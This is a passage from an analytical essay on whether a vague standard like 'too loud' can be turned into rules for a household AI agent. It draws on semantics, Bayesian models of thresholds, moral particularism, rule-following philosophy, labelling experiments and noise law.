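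The economist Barton Lipman proved that when speaker and listener want the same thing, a vague language never does strictly better than a precise one. This seems to support always replacing the vague word in a specification with a number. Lipman counts a language as vague if speakers sometimes choose at random between two words for the same thing. In *Explaining vague language*, Égré and Spector (2024) object to this definition because a speaker might call a square a "rectangle" half the time and a "rhombus" the other half, even though both words are perfectly precise. They define a vague expression as one whose truth conditions contain an open parameter, such as the *θ* in "loud".

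Égré and colleagues show that vagueness, defined this way, can help a speaker who lacks exact information. Someone who saw a crowd at a party might be certain only that it had between 40 and 100 people, and think 70 most likely. "Between 40 and 100" is safe but leaves out the best guess, and "between 60 and 80" may be false. "Around 70" conveys the best guess without ruling out 85. The resident who says "don't let it get too loud" is arguably in a similar position, since few people know what level they want in decibels. An engineer who turns the instruction into "at most 62 dB(A)" makes it easier to check, but also attributes to the resident a precise wish they never had.

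### How a listener infers the threshold

Kennedy and McNally let context fix the comparison class, but *Fixing free parameters*, a chapter of an online textbook, complains that semanticists "punt on the mechanism" by which context does such things. Daniel Lassiter and Noah Goodman proposed a model in which a listener who hears "it's loud" knows neither the sound level nor the threshold, and infers both together by considering which combinations would have led a sensible speaker to say so.

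The model has three layers, which Xiang and colleagues and Scontras and colleagues both set out. At the bottom is an imaginary literal listener who knows the threshold and, on hearing "loud", rules out every level below it. Above that is a speaker who chooses what to say according to how much it would help the literal listener to identify the true level, less a cost for the effort of speaking. The actual listener is at the top and reasons backwards from the speaker's choice:

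P(*ℓ*, *θ* | "loud") ∝ P(speaker says "loud" | *ℓ*, *θ*) × P(*ℓ*) × P(*θ*)

Here *ℓ* is the level, P(*ℓ*) is the listener's prior, or belief about how common each level is, and ∝ means "proportional to". The listener starts with no view about the threshold, so P(*θ*) is the same for every value. The speaker's part of the model is:

P(speaker says *u* | *ℓ*, *θ*) ∝ exp(*λ* × (ln P(*ℓ* | *u*, *θ*) − cost(*u*)))

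P(*ℓ* | *u*, *θ*) is the literal listener's belief after hearing *u*, and *λ* controls how strictly the speaker picks the most useful option.

A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. A friend telephones from a library and either says "it's loud in here" or doesn't mention the noise. Libraries are at 40 dB(A) on half of visits, 50 on 30%, 60 on 15% and 70 on 5%. Let *λ* be 4, and set the cost of speaking at ln 4. If *G* is the share of visits on which the level reaches *θ*, saying "loud" multiplies the literal listener's probability for the true level by 1/*G*, and the cost cancels a factor of 4. For any level at or above the threshold, the formula then reduces to:

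P(speaker says "loud") = 1 / (1 + (4*G*)⁴)

With a threshold of 40, "loud" would be true on every visit and give no information, so the friend would say it only 0.4% of the time. With a threshold of 60, it would be true on 20% of visits, and the friend would say it on 71% of those. With a threshold of 70, it would be true on only 5% of visits, and the friend would almost always say it on those.

The listener multiplies each figure by the prior for the level. For a level of 60 and a threshold of 60, the product is 0.15 × 0.71, or 0.106. The products for the ten possible combinations add up to 0.225, so this combination has a probability of about 47%. The same calculation for a bar, with a prior that runs from 60 to 90 dB(A), gives the right-hand half of the table.

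| Level in dB(A) | Library, before | Library, after "it's loud" | Bar, before | Bar, after "it's loud" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 1% | – | – |
| 50 | 30% | 8% | – | – |
| 60 | 15% | 51% | 20% | under 1% |
| 70 | 5% | 39% | 45% | 3% |
| 80 | – | – | 25% | 30% |
| 90 | – | – | 10% | 66% |

The listener expects an average of about 63 dB(A) in the library and 86 dB(A) in the bar. The most likely threshold is 60 dB(A) for the library (63% probability) and 90 dB(A) for the bar (54%). The word has the same meaning in both calculations, and the results differ only because of what the listener knows about libraries and bars.

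The result depends on the settings. With *λ* at 1 and no cost, the most likely threshold for the library falls to 40 dB(A), at which every visit counts as loud. Researchers usually fit both numbers to people's answers, since no theory determines their values.

Xiang and colleagues tested the model against human judgements. To find out what people consider common, they showed 97 participants 48 sets of five pictures, such as candles of different heights, and asked which picture in each set was "the most likely", a question they admit sounds unnatural. In two further experiments they asked whether sentences such as "the candle is tall" were true, and what height people took the candle to have on hearing them. With these answers as priors, the Bayesian models predicted what people took the sentence to communicate better than whether they judged it true, mainly because the models put the thresholds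 in the wrong places. This is a problem for using such a model to control volume, because the control would depend on the threshold.

In a rival model by Qing and Franke (2014), which Xiang and colleagues also tested, a threshold is a convention that a community settles on because it makes communication efficient. A machine could then learn the convention once instead of working it out in every conversation. But both models get their thresholds from beliefs about how common each degree is, which limits their use in specifying "too loud". If a bar plays music at 90 dB(A) every night, 90 dB(A) is not loud for that bar, but it may still be too loud for two people to hear each other.

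### Comparing a sound with a purpose

On the standard analysis of "too", the comparison is with what some purpose allows, and other sounds don't come into it. Meier (2003), in *The Meaning of Too, Enough, and So... That*, treats a sentence such as "the music is too loud for the child to sleep" as containing a hidden conditional: if the music were at such-and-such a level, the child could sleep. The sentence is true if the actual level is higher than the highest level that satisfies the conditional:

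actual level > max {*d* : if the music were at level *d*, the child could sleep}

If the child can sleep with sound levels up to 45 dB(A), and people can talk comfortably with levels up to 70 dB(A), then music at 60 dB(A) is too loud for sleep but not for conversation. "Too" can also come with an amount. Li (2015), in *The ingredients of comparison*, gives the example of trousers that should be 34 inches long but are 36, which makes them two inches too long. By the same subtraction, the music is 15 decibels too loud for the child to sleep.

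This explains why a sound can be too loud without being loud, and the reverse. A clock ticking at 35 dB(A) isn't loud by any ordinary comparison, but it may be too loud for someone recording a voice-over. The smoke alarm in the living room is loud, but not too loud for an alarm.

"Too" can also remove some of the vagueness. Xiang and colleagues point out that "too long to fit in the rack" has a definite threshold, because the rack has a definite size. "Slightly long" sounds odd if it means "having a small amount of length", but "slightly too long" is fine because there is a definite point to exceed. A child's sleep gives a less definite threshold, because the chance of waking presumably rises gradually with the sound level. Someone has to decide what chance is acceptable before "the child can sleep" can be turned into a figure like 45. NIOSH made a similar decision about hearing loss when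 it chose 85 dB(A).

In Meier's account, the context-dependence of "too" comes from one word, the "could" in the hidden conditional, which can express several kinds of possibility. In examples from the linguist Roger Schwarzschild, the sun is too hot to touch because nobody *can* touch it, and a girl is too young to be married because she *shouldn't* be. "Too loud for the child to sleep" is like the first example, so a parent could find the limit with a decibel meter. "Too loud for a Sunday" is more like the second, and measurement can't determine the limit unless somebody has already said what is proper on Sundays.

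Erlewine (2025), in *On the role of causation in sufficiency and excess*, proposes a causal analysis instead. On his view, the music is too loud for the child to sleep if its being that loud is enough to prevent the child from sleeping. He argues against the older view in a handout written under the name mitcho, *When just enough is too much* (mitcho, 2024). One of his counterexamples is a dog park in Lansing, Michigan, which bans dogs of 26 pounds and above from its area for small dogs. A dog of exactly 26 pounds is too heavy, but there is no greatest permitted weight for it to exceed, because 25.9 pounds is allowed, so is 25.99, and so on. A rule that music must stay below 45 dB(A) likewise sets no greatest permitted level.

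This difference hardly matters for a household agent. If the microphone measures in whole decibels, the greatest permitted level is 44 and the two analyses agree, much as mitcho observes about any scale that people round off. A more practical difference appears when an outcome has several causes. The sun is too hot to touch, even though its distance would stop us anyway. Likewise, on the causal analysis, music can be too loud for a child to sleep even if a toothache would keep the child awake anyway. The agent could then be right that the music is too loud, but turning it down would not get the child to sleep.

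Both analyses assume that there is a purpose, but there may not always be one. *Sufficiency and Excess* asks whether "too young" always means too young for something in particular, and whether that something always involves what a person is *able* to do. People wince and say "that's too loud" without having sleep or conversation in mind. A defender of the purpose view can answer that the purpose is comfort. This may well be right, but it risks being circular. If being comfortable with the music just means not finding it too loud, then "too loud for comfort" adds nothing to the original complaint, and an engineer can't use it to set a limit.

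### A fixed rule with an open parameter

Context-dependence does not by itself show that nobody can specify a standard. The resident's verdict can depend entirely on the situation while the rule behind it stays the same:

*V*(*x*, *c*) = "too loud" if *x* > *m*(*p*, *c*)

Here *m*(*p*, *c*) is the highest level that purpose *p* allows in situation *c*. The rule is short, and it doesn't change when the party ends or the child falls asleep. A fixed cap *L* failed because it used a constant where the meaning of "too" requires a function. Many words depend on context in this way without causing trouble. In an example from Xiang and colleagues, a park ranger in Indiana asks visitors, "Are you a resident?" Everyone understands that the question is about Indiana, though in another state's park it would be about that state.

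So context-dependence is no evidence for reading A, that no finite description of the judgement exists. It is also weaker evidence than it seems for reading C, that no fixed description stays right, because a threshold can move a long way while the standard stays the same. Where the purpose is clear and its limit can be measured, as with hearing damage, people can fill in *m* and the specification works.

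But a rule with an open parameter is incomplete until somebody supplies *p*. The ranger's question works because it has one obvious answer. The people in a household on a Saturday night have many purposes at once. The child's sleep plainly counts, but it is less clear whether a teenager's wish to annoy his brother does. The agent also has to know whose purposes to consider. They might include those of the guests, and of a neighbour who is revising for an exam and has never given the agent an instruction.

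Listing every purpose doesn't resolve the conflicts between them. Suppose the dancers want at least 75 dB(A) and the child upstairs needs at most 45 in the bedroom, where the music arrives 10 decibels quieter. The child's limit is then 55 at the speakers, so no setting satisfies everyone. At 65, a parent who says "it's too loud" and a guest who says "it's too quiet" are both right, each about a different purpose. Their statements are compatible, but they still disagree about what to do, and clarifying what the words mean wouldn't change either person's mind.

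The agent could settle such cases with a simple rule. It could always obey the strictest limit, but then one person asleep within earshot would be enough to stop any party, and the agent would have to mute the smoke alarm, which is far above the limit for sleep. It could side with the larger group, but then twenty dancers would always prevail over one child. Or it could give each purpose a weight and choose the volume with the best total, but someone would first have to decide how many minutes of dancing are worth an hour of a child's sleep. Each of these rules is as short and fixed as the rule for "too", but a household would probably soon reject any of them and start adding exceptions, such as one for the smoke alarm.

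## Could a longer list of rules capture the judgement?

A household that is unhappy with a simple rule can keep adding exceptions. Suppose the resident starts with a cap and amends it each time the agent gets something wrong, with later rules overriding earlier ones:

1. Keep the speakers at or below 80 dB(A).
2. If a child is asleep in the room, keep them at or below 45.
3. If the sound is a smoke alarm, play it at full volume.
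4. If somebody has reported that the smoke is only burnt toast, go back to rule 2.
5. If that somebody is four years old, go back to rule 3.

Each new fact can reverse a judgement that something is too loud. *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (Jackson, Pettit and Smith, 2000) describes a similar moral case. We hear that someone broke a promise and think it was wrong. Then we learn that breaking it saved a life, and change our minds. Then we learn that many more people died as a result, and return to our original view.

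If 20 yes-or-no facts can matter, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible situations. A resident who named a limit for each one, at ten seconds apiece and without sleeping, would finish in about 121 days. This looks like a proof that the list is hopeless, but it proves very little. If 12 of the facts never change the verdict (whether the curtains are drawn, say), only 256 situations are left. The other facts may also act in regular ways. In the simplest case, each fact moves the limit by a fixed number of decibels:

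limit = *b* + *a*₁*f*₁ + *a*₂*f*₂ + … + *a*₂₀*f*₂₀

Here *f*₁ is 1 if the first fact is true and 0 if it isn't, *a*₁ is the adjustment for that fact, and *b* is the limit when none of the facts is true. This rule needs only 21 numbers.

It also fails almost at once. If *b* is 80, a sleeping child takes off 35 and an alarm adds 20, then the limit for an alarm near a sleeping child is 65, and the agent turns down an alarm that should play at 75. The household can repair this with an extra term of +35 that applies only when both facts are true. Allowing a term like this for every pair of facts, or every group of three, makes the rule longer, but not impossibly long:

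| What gets its own number | Numbers needed |
|---|---|
| Every combination of facts | 1,048,576 |
| Each fact, plus *b* | 21 |
| Each fact and each pair, plus *b* | 211 |
| Each fact, pair and group of three, plus *b* | 1,351 |

So the length of the list depends on how regular the judgement is, which can't be established by counting combinations. The count also assumes that somebody has already named the 20 facts. The FAA's researchers named six in advance to explain why airports differ, but had little success. Philosophers who doubt that rules can capture human judgement have disputed both that the judgement is regular and that the relevant facts can be named in advance. They have also asked whether people would still need judgement to apply a finished list.

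### Facts that change sides

The extra term for the alarm is a small example of what the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, calls the holism of reasons. A fact that is a reason for something in one case may be no reason in another, or a reason against it. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red, its looking red is a reason to believe it is blue. Similarly, the fact that a sound carries into the bedroom counts against music but in favour of an alarm.

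Dancy argues, roughly, that good moral judgement neither consists in applying principles nor needs them. A moral principle implies that some feature always settles the verdict, or at least always counts in the same direction, but what a feature contributes can depend on the rest of the situation. Dancy thinks that an experienced judge knows a range of differences that a feature such as cruelty can make, much as a competent speaker knows many uses of "and" without reducing them to one core meaning. This view is called particularism, and its opponents are called generalists.

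The fact that a feature's contribution varies does not show that there are no rules, because the variation can itself be regular. In the formula with the extra term, a sleeping child lowers the limit by 35 decibels when there is no alarm and makes no difference when there is one. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, two leading generalists, make this objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016). They point out that Kant, who defended moral principles, arguably let the importance of happiness vary. On their reading, the fact that an action would make someone happy counts in its favour if the happiness is consistent with Kant's supreme moral principle, and otherwise counts for nothing.

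Dancy replies that any principles compatible with holism would be "cosmic accidents". That is some reason to distrust them in untested cases, because we have no reason to expect an accidental pattern to continue. In cases already tested, an engineer might not mind the accident, since the rule would still be right.

A particularist who wants to get from holism to reading A, that no finite description of the judgement exists, must also claim that no finite formula can express how reasons combine into a verdict. Selim Berker (2007) argues that particularists do hold this claim, and that it undermines their position. They describe a reason as something that "counts in favour" of an action, and he can't see what this means if there is no statable way for reasons to add up to a verdict. Giving up the claim would commit them to numerous exceptionless principles. Holism without the claim supports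 only a modest version of reading B, that nobody can write the description in advance, because anyone who gives each fact a fixed weight is likely to get some cases wrong.

### Rules for applying rules

Even with a complete list of rules, somebody has to decide whether the child is asleep. Ludwig Wittgenstein raised the general problem in sections 138–242 of his *Philosophical Investigations*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) treats Saul Kripke's 1982 book as the most widely discussed commentary on it.

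Kripke imagines someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57, and who now works out that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant "quus", which gives the same answers as "plus" for numbers below 57 and gives 5 for everything else. No past answer rules this out. The person could explain that adding means counting two heaps together, but the sceptic can reinterpret "counting" in the same way. Every rule for interpreting a rule needs interpreting too, so *Regresses, Rules, and Representation* describes the problem as an infinite regress of interpretations. (Kripke did not endorse the argument. He presented it as Wittgenstein's reasoning had struck him, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* point out.)

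Wittgenstein thought that people apply rules alike because they have had similar training and share a way of life. Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya (2024) extend this view to machines in *Philosophical Investigations into AI Alignment*. They argue that rules always leave room for unconventional uses, so people also have an alignment problem with one another, which common training keeps under control.

This is the best argument for reading D, that even a correctly worded rule does not determine how it should be applied. But it applies to every rule, so it can't explain what is special about human standards. Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya accept that it covers 3 + 3, yet people rely on calculators without trouble. McDowell's argument that virtue can't be codified, which borrows from Wittgenstein, meets the same objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If Kant's principle were no worse off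 than the most basic rule of logic, "Kantians could sleep easily". Rules do differ in how far people's training overlaps. Nearly everyone continues 2, 4, 6 in the same way, but not everyone would agree about the sixteen-year-old dozing in headphones.

Friedrich Waismann, who had worked with Wittgenstein, made a more specific point in a paper of 1945 called "Verifiability", which introduced the term "open texture". Suppose there is a cat next door, and it grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. Is it still a cat? The word has served us well, and more precise measurement of the animal wouldn't help, because nobody made provision for such a thing. We could now add a clause about giant cats, but we can't add clauses for every surprise. (The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart later applied the idea to statutes.)

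A household rule about decibels has open texture too. A guest might arrive with hearing implants that receive the speakers' signal directly, and hear very loud sound while the room is at 30 dB(A). The rule limits only the level in the room because, before this guest, there was no other level to limit. This supports readings B and D. It doesn't support reading A, because the household can decide each surprising case when it arises and write the decision down. Waismann's argument also didn't establish how often surprises occur, and there may not be many in one living room.

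### Whether there is a pattern to find

John McDowell denies that adding rules would ever complete the list. His paper "Virtue and Reason" (1979) is about kindness and other virtues, but its argument also applies to judgements of loudness. A kind person reliably sees what a situation requires. Drawing on Wittgenstein, McDowell argues that this consistency does not prove they are applying a principle, even unconsciously, that an observer could write down, since even continuing a series of numbers depends on shared human reactions. He adds that however carefully someone codifies their view of what virtue requires, applying the code mechanically will strike them as wrong in some cases, even if their view has not changed.

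McDowell describes someone whose standard stays the same but whose rules still fail to capture it, so his argument supports reading A, or at least B. If the person had changed their mind, the case would instead be an example of reading C, that no fixed description stays right.

But it gives us little reason to accept reading A. Removing one reason to believe in a formula doesn't show that no formula exists. Generalists have replied that people can simply "see" that a sentence is ungrammatical, even though grammar may follow rules. McDowell's claim that awkward cases will always turn up is plausible, but it is a prediction about people writing codes, so it bears mainly on reading B.

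Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply more ambitiously that there must be a principle, even if nobody can state it. We learn a word such as "right" from a finite number of examples, and then apply it to new cases, often in agreement with other people. They argue that this would be very hard to explain unless the examples shared a pattern that a learner could pick up from their ordinary, descriptive features, and that this pattern is the principle. Children learn "too loud" this way. After a few hundred complaints about drums and shouting, they can usually tell that a motorbike outside a hospital is too loud, though nobody has mentioned motorbikes.

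A particularist can answer that the pattern is visible only to someone who already shares the relevant concerns. Philosophers call this shapelessness, meaning that the actions we call cruel share no pattern that can be described without referring to cruelty. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, offers a limited defence of the idea against Jackson, Pettit and Smith. If shapelessness means only that the *meaning* of "cruel" contains no descriptive pattern, someone might still discover one by studying cruel acts. To rule that out, the particularist has to claim that no such pattern exists, and McKeever and Ridge reasonably reply that nobody can establish this just by thinking about concepts.

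A person with practical wisdom judges well across a full range of new situations. McKeever and Ridge also argue that this is possible only if a finite number of considerations can act as reasons, and a finite number of other facts can strengthen, weaken or cancel them in regular ways. This structure closely resembles the formula with 211 numbers. Mark Schroeder objects that McKeever and Ridge assume people are wiser than they really are, and others describe wisdom as a broad skill that can fail in completely new circumstances. This objection is reassuring for the household agent, because a rule list would be good enough if it failed only where a sensible parent also failed.

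The argument from the finite brain shows that people's dispositions have a finite description, but that description includes their mistakes. Kripke uses addition as an example. People sometimes forget to carry a digit, so a description of what they *would* answer isn't a description of what they *mean*. Both sides in the moral debate also agree that a table linking every possible situation to a verdict wouldn't count as a principle, because it would be full of irrelevant detail and explain nothing. An engineer could use a table that explains nothing, but not one that reproduces people's mistakes.

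Reading A is therefore false of the judgements people are disposed to make. These arguments don't settle whether it is also false of the *correct* judgements, because they don't settle what makes a judgement correct. Richard Holton (2002) defends a position in between. He holds that each moral truth has a principle that explains it, but that no finite set of principles explains them all. He suggests that a sound principle contains a hidden "that's it": if an action is a lie, and that's it, the action is wrong. The household could likewise adopt the rule that if music is above 45 dB(A) while a child is asleep, and that's it, the music is too loud. The rule may well be true, but the agent can't use it until somebody explains what else could be relevant.

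### Skill that people can't put into words

Even if there is a pattern, the people who follow it may not be able to state it. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His best-known example, from an earlier book, is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall steers into the fall. For a given angle of lean, the sharpness of the curve must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so halving the speed requires a curve four times as sharp. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and learning it won't help them stay upright.

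But Polanyi could write the formula down. Although the cyclist's knowledge is tacit, an observer may be able to state it. So the example supports reading B if residents have to write their own rules, but gives it much weaker support if someone else can study how they behave and write the rules for them.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, and his brother Stuart were more pessimistic in *Mind over Machine* (1986). A learner driver follows an instructor's rule to change gear at fixed speeds. With more experience they also listen to the engine, and an expert changes gear without thinking about it. The brothers argued that experts who have to state their rules fall back on the ones they learned as beginners, which no longer guide them. If the brothers were right, asking residents what makes music too loud would produce beginners' rules, such as "nothing noisy after ten o'clock", which the residents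 don't follow.

Their target was symbolic AI, the attempt to build intelligence out of explicit rules. LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, compares the failures of symbolic AI with the rigidity of the objective functions engineers use today. But machines no longer depend on experts to state their rules, so they may be able to learn a standard that people can't state, as in Soares's example of spotting cats in videos.

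### Criteria that changed during grading

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine people who built products with language models for a living try to state a standard. In the assigned task, GPT-3.5-Turbo had to pick out up to three well-known people or other entities from each of 100 tweets and describe each in a sentence. The participants had up to 40 minutes to produce automatic tests that would separate good outputs from bad ones. A tool called EvalGen suggested criteria, which participants could edit. They then graded outputs with a thumbs up or down while the tool searched for tests that matched their grades.

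The participants' criteria changed as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them first insisted that every extracted entity be a proper noun, but later wanted to require this only of most entities. Another participant was unsure whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet contained "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

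Adding a criterion for an unforeseen failure is what reading B predicts. Relaxing "all" to "most" is closer to reading C, because the participants had stated a standard and then lowered it after seeing the model's output. Reading D also fits one case, in which two participants wanted to ban hashtags. One meant that the output shouldn't contain the # character, and the other meant that it should leave out anything mentioned in a hashtag. The tool gave them the same test, which searched for the character.

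Shankar and colleagues infer that it is "impossible" to settle the criteria fully before people have judged some of the outputs. Nine people and 40 minutes are too little evidence for "impossible". Most of the participants were also grading somebody else's task, so some may have been forming a standard for the first time rather than drifting from an old one. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped, because the criteria were adapting to the outputs, and they compare the participants to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they read the essays. That is a reasonable guess, but they didn't test it. A resident who has been complaining about noise for thirty years ought to drift less than someone judging a set of tweets for the first time.

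### Judging facts and judging violations

In a larger experiment, reported in *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) gave people the rule in advance. They invented four codes: a dress code, a school meals policy, rules about dogs in an apartment building and guidelines for comments in an online forum. Each code banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code they collected 2,000 pictures or snippets of text, and 20 people judged each item in each of two conditions.

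In the descriptive condition, people never saw the code. They said whether each of the three features was present, and the researchers recorded a violation if they said yes to any of them. In the normative condition, people read the code, decided whether the item broke it and then selected the features that justified their decision. Since an item broke the code if it had any of the features, the two methods should have given the same results.

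Working from the factual answers produced more violations than direct judgements did under all four codes, by less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and by 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. Balagopalan and colleagues also tested each item separately. The share of items with a significant difference ranged from 3.5% for comments to 37.8% for meals, and rose to 63% for meals on which the descriptive labellers had disagreed substantially. The figure for comments could be due to chance, since a test at the 5% level can flag up to one item in 20 that way. Another of their measures, which ignores the direction of the difference, gives about 10 points for clothing and comments, but two random groups of 20 people would differ by about that much on an item that a fifth of the population calls a violation. The consistent direction of the gap is better evidence than its size on any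 one item.

To test whether people in the descriptive condition answered differently because they didn't know what the question was for, the researchers told a further group its purpose, for example that they were assessing whether clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting". A significant gap remained. Rewording the question to ask about compliance instead of violation made no significant difference.

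Balagopalan and colleagues conclude that judging a violation is a holistic process, which doesn't divide neatly into finding facts and applying a rule. They also suggest a simpler explanation that fits their data, which is that people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer could get somebody into trouble. Someone may call a dog "large" in conversation and still hesitate to call it large enough to evict. If that is the whole explanation, an engineer could write the stricter threshold into the rule. Some of the gap may also come from careless answers adding up across questions. Someone who carelessly answers yes 5% of the time will do so at least once in three questions 14% of the time. People in the normative condition were less likely to report 11 of the 12 individual features, which seems to count against this second explanation. But they reported features as reasons for a verdict,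 so anyone who saw no violation had little reason to select any.

Whatever its cause, the gap matters for anyone who builds a rule list from factual labels. Models trained on the descriptive answers were more likely to find violations than people who judged violations directly. Using those answers reduced accuracy as much as corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. An engineer who paid strangers to label recordings as "child asleep" or "music audible", then combined the labels with an if-then rule, might produce an agent stricter than parents would be. This is good evidence for reading D in a practical form. Everyone in the normative condition had the same short text, which used the same words as the factual questions, but people applied those words differently when a verdict depended on them. All the participants came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk,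 an online labour market, so the size of the effect may be different elsewhere.

### A claimed proof of impossibility

Experiments can show that people find it hard to specify a standard, but only a proof could show that nobody ever could. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys theorems about the limits of AI and finds that some are too specific or rest on implicit assumptions that limit their application. *What is Harm?* (Young, 2025), a preprint that also rests on such assumptions, claims to prove that nobody can completely specify "harm" if harm is external to the specification. The argument would also apply to "too loud", since what counts as too loud is external to any list of rules about it.

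The proof uses two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(*O*) is the average uncertainty about the true verdict *O*, measured in bits. If the music is too loud on half of all evenings, H(*O*) is 1 bit. The mutual information I(*O*; *R*) is the amount of that uncertainty that disappears once we know what the rules *R* imply. The two are related by an identity:

I(*O*; *R*) = H(*O*) − H(*O* | *R*)

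The last term is the uncertainty that remains. If the rules give the right answer on 90% of evenings and err equally in both directions, they remove 0.53 bits, compared with the whole bit if they are right every time.

Young's theorem is that the mutual information I(*O*; *R*) is always strictly less than the entropy H(*O*), so some uncertainty about *O* must remain. The proof sketch starts from the premise that *O* contains information the specification lacks, because *O* is external to it. A perfect specification would determine *O* completely, which contradicts that premise.

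The first step assumes the conclusion. Claiming that *O* contains information missing from the rules means claiming that H(*O* | *R*) is greater than zero, which by the identity is the theorem itself. Being external in the ordinary sense doesn't imply this. For example, a photograph of a tossed coin is external to the coin, but it removes all uncertainty about which side came up. If "external" instead means "not fully captured by the rules", the theorem is true only by definition.

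A more limited version of the argument works. Suppose the verdict depends on a fact that the rules leave out, as the fixed cap leaves out whether there is a party or a sleeping child. If the two situations are equally likely and the music is always at 75 dB(A), H(*O*) is 1 bit and the cap removes none of that uncertainty. This proves that a particular specification is incomplete. To extend the proof to all specifications, one would have to show that every list of rules leaves out some relevant fact, which is what the philosophers were already arguing about.

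Young also proposes the ratio I(*O*; *R*)/H(*O*) as a measure of how well aligned a system is. A set of rules that got every case wrong would score a perfect 1, because reversing its answers would give the right ones. The preprint's empirical test checks whether I(*O*; *R*) is less than *or equal to* H(*O*), which is true of any two variables. Its further claims, such as that no finite process can learn the complete meaning of an ambiguous concept, are conjectures with supporting arguments. Young concedes that the proof relies on assumptions that others could challenge.

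*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a more careful claim. It locates the fault in closure, meaning that someone fixes the specification and stops revising it (reading C), rather than in values resisting formal representation. It contrasts this claim with impossibility results by Yao (2025), including one that checking a system's safety is coNP-complete, which means roughly that no known method can do it quickly in every case as the problem grows. Even if that result is right, it concerns large problems. For a household with 20 yes-or-no facts, an ordinary laptop could check all 1,048,576 combinations in about a second.

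Reading B may not need a theorem. Economists have long known that people sign contracts with gaps, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that their explanations also apply to reward functions, which it says designers routinely can't specify perfectly. On these accounts, people leave gaps because they don't share all the relevant information, and because analysing every problem and drafting and enforcing the terms would take time, effort and money. The resident who stopped at rule 5 could probably have thought of a rule 6, but it would have taken the evening.

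## How has the law tried to define excessive noise?

A town that fines people for noise has less freedom than a household to leave gaps in its rules, because it ought to tell people beforehand what it will punish. It can use a rule, which fixes the test in advance (such as a limit of 65 decibels), or a standard, which leaves the decision to judgement at the time (such as a ban on "unreasonable noise"). American towns have tried both, and judges have criticised both at length.

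### Hart's park and Kaplow's costs

The best-known example of a rule that does not settle every case also concerns peace and quiet. In 1958 H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. It plainly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart called the clear cases the core of the word's meaning and the doubtful ones its penumbra.

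In *The Concept of Law* (1961), H.L.A. Hart gave two reasons why lawmakers can't remove the penumbra of unclear cases around a rule. They can't foresee every combination of facts, and so they haven't fully decided what they want. People who ban vehicles from a park have decided that quiet matters more than driving. They may never have considered whether it also matters more than a child's fun until a child turns up with an electric toy car. They then have to choose, and their choice makes the aim of the rule more definite.

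Hart's second reason is the bigger problem for value specification because, although a careful observer might discover a preference that the resident can't put into words, nobody can discover one that the resident hasn't formed yet. This strengthens reading B, that nobody can write the description in advance, and also limits what a machine could learn by watching.

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied that even the core depends on a rule's purpose. In his example, local patriots want to put a working military truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. It is certainly a truck, but does the rule forbid it? The example supports reading D, that even a right text doesn't settle how it applies. Hart's defenders can say that the rule clearly forbids the truck and that the town should make an exception. On that view, the rule's meaning is clear enough, and the fault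 lies in what it requires.

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow treats the choice between rules and standards as a question of cost. He distinguishes them by when someone works out what the law requires. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, so rules cost more to write. A judge decides what a standard requires afterwards, and anyone who wants to obey it has to predict the judge's decision, so standards cost more to apply.

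In an invented example, a town needs 1,000 hours of study to write a decibel rule but only 40 to agree on "no unreasonable noise". A dispute takes one hour to settle with a meter and nine without one.

| | Rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to write | 1,000 | 40 |
| Total after 20 disputes | 1,020 | 220 |
| Total after 120 disputes | 1,120 | 1,120 |
| Total after 1,000 disputes | 2,000 | 9,040 |

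The rule takes less time overall than the standard after (1,000 − 40)/(9 − 1) = 120 disputes, provided the disputes are similar enough for one study to cover them. If the 120 disputes fall into ten kinds, from barking to drilling, and each kind needs its own study, the rules take 10,120 hours and the standard still takes 1,120.

Kaplow also points out that a rule can be complex, so a town that wants its rule to account for context can do the extra work of writing a longer one.

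### Two vague laws that survived

Under the US Constitution, a criminal law is void if it is too vague. In the 1940s, Trenton, New Jersey, banned sound trucks that emitted "loud and raucous" noises on public streets. A man named Kovacs was convicted after apparently using a loudspeaker to comment on a labour dispute. He argued that nobody could tell what the words meant. In *Kovacs v. Cooper* (1949), Justice Stanley Reed of the U.S. Supreme Court gave this argument "only a passing reference". He wrote that although the words were abstract, daily use had given them a meaning accurate enough for anyone interested.

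The decision was narrower than the general approval of "loud and raucous" for which later courts cite it. The vote was 5–4, according to *Kovacs v. Cooper (1949)* in Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment encyclopedia, and only two other justices joined Reed's opinion. The U.S. Supreme Court also limited its holding to the ordinance "as applied to the defendant in this case". Justice Hugo Black objected in dissent that Kovacs was charged only with operating a sound truck, and that nobody had shown the noise to be loud and raucous. Reed's argument from daily use is sound for clear cases but doesn't help much with borderline ones.

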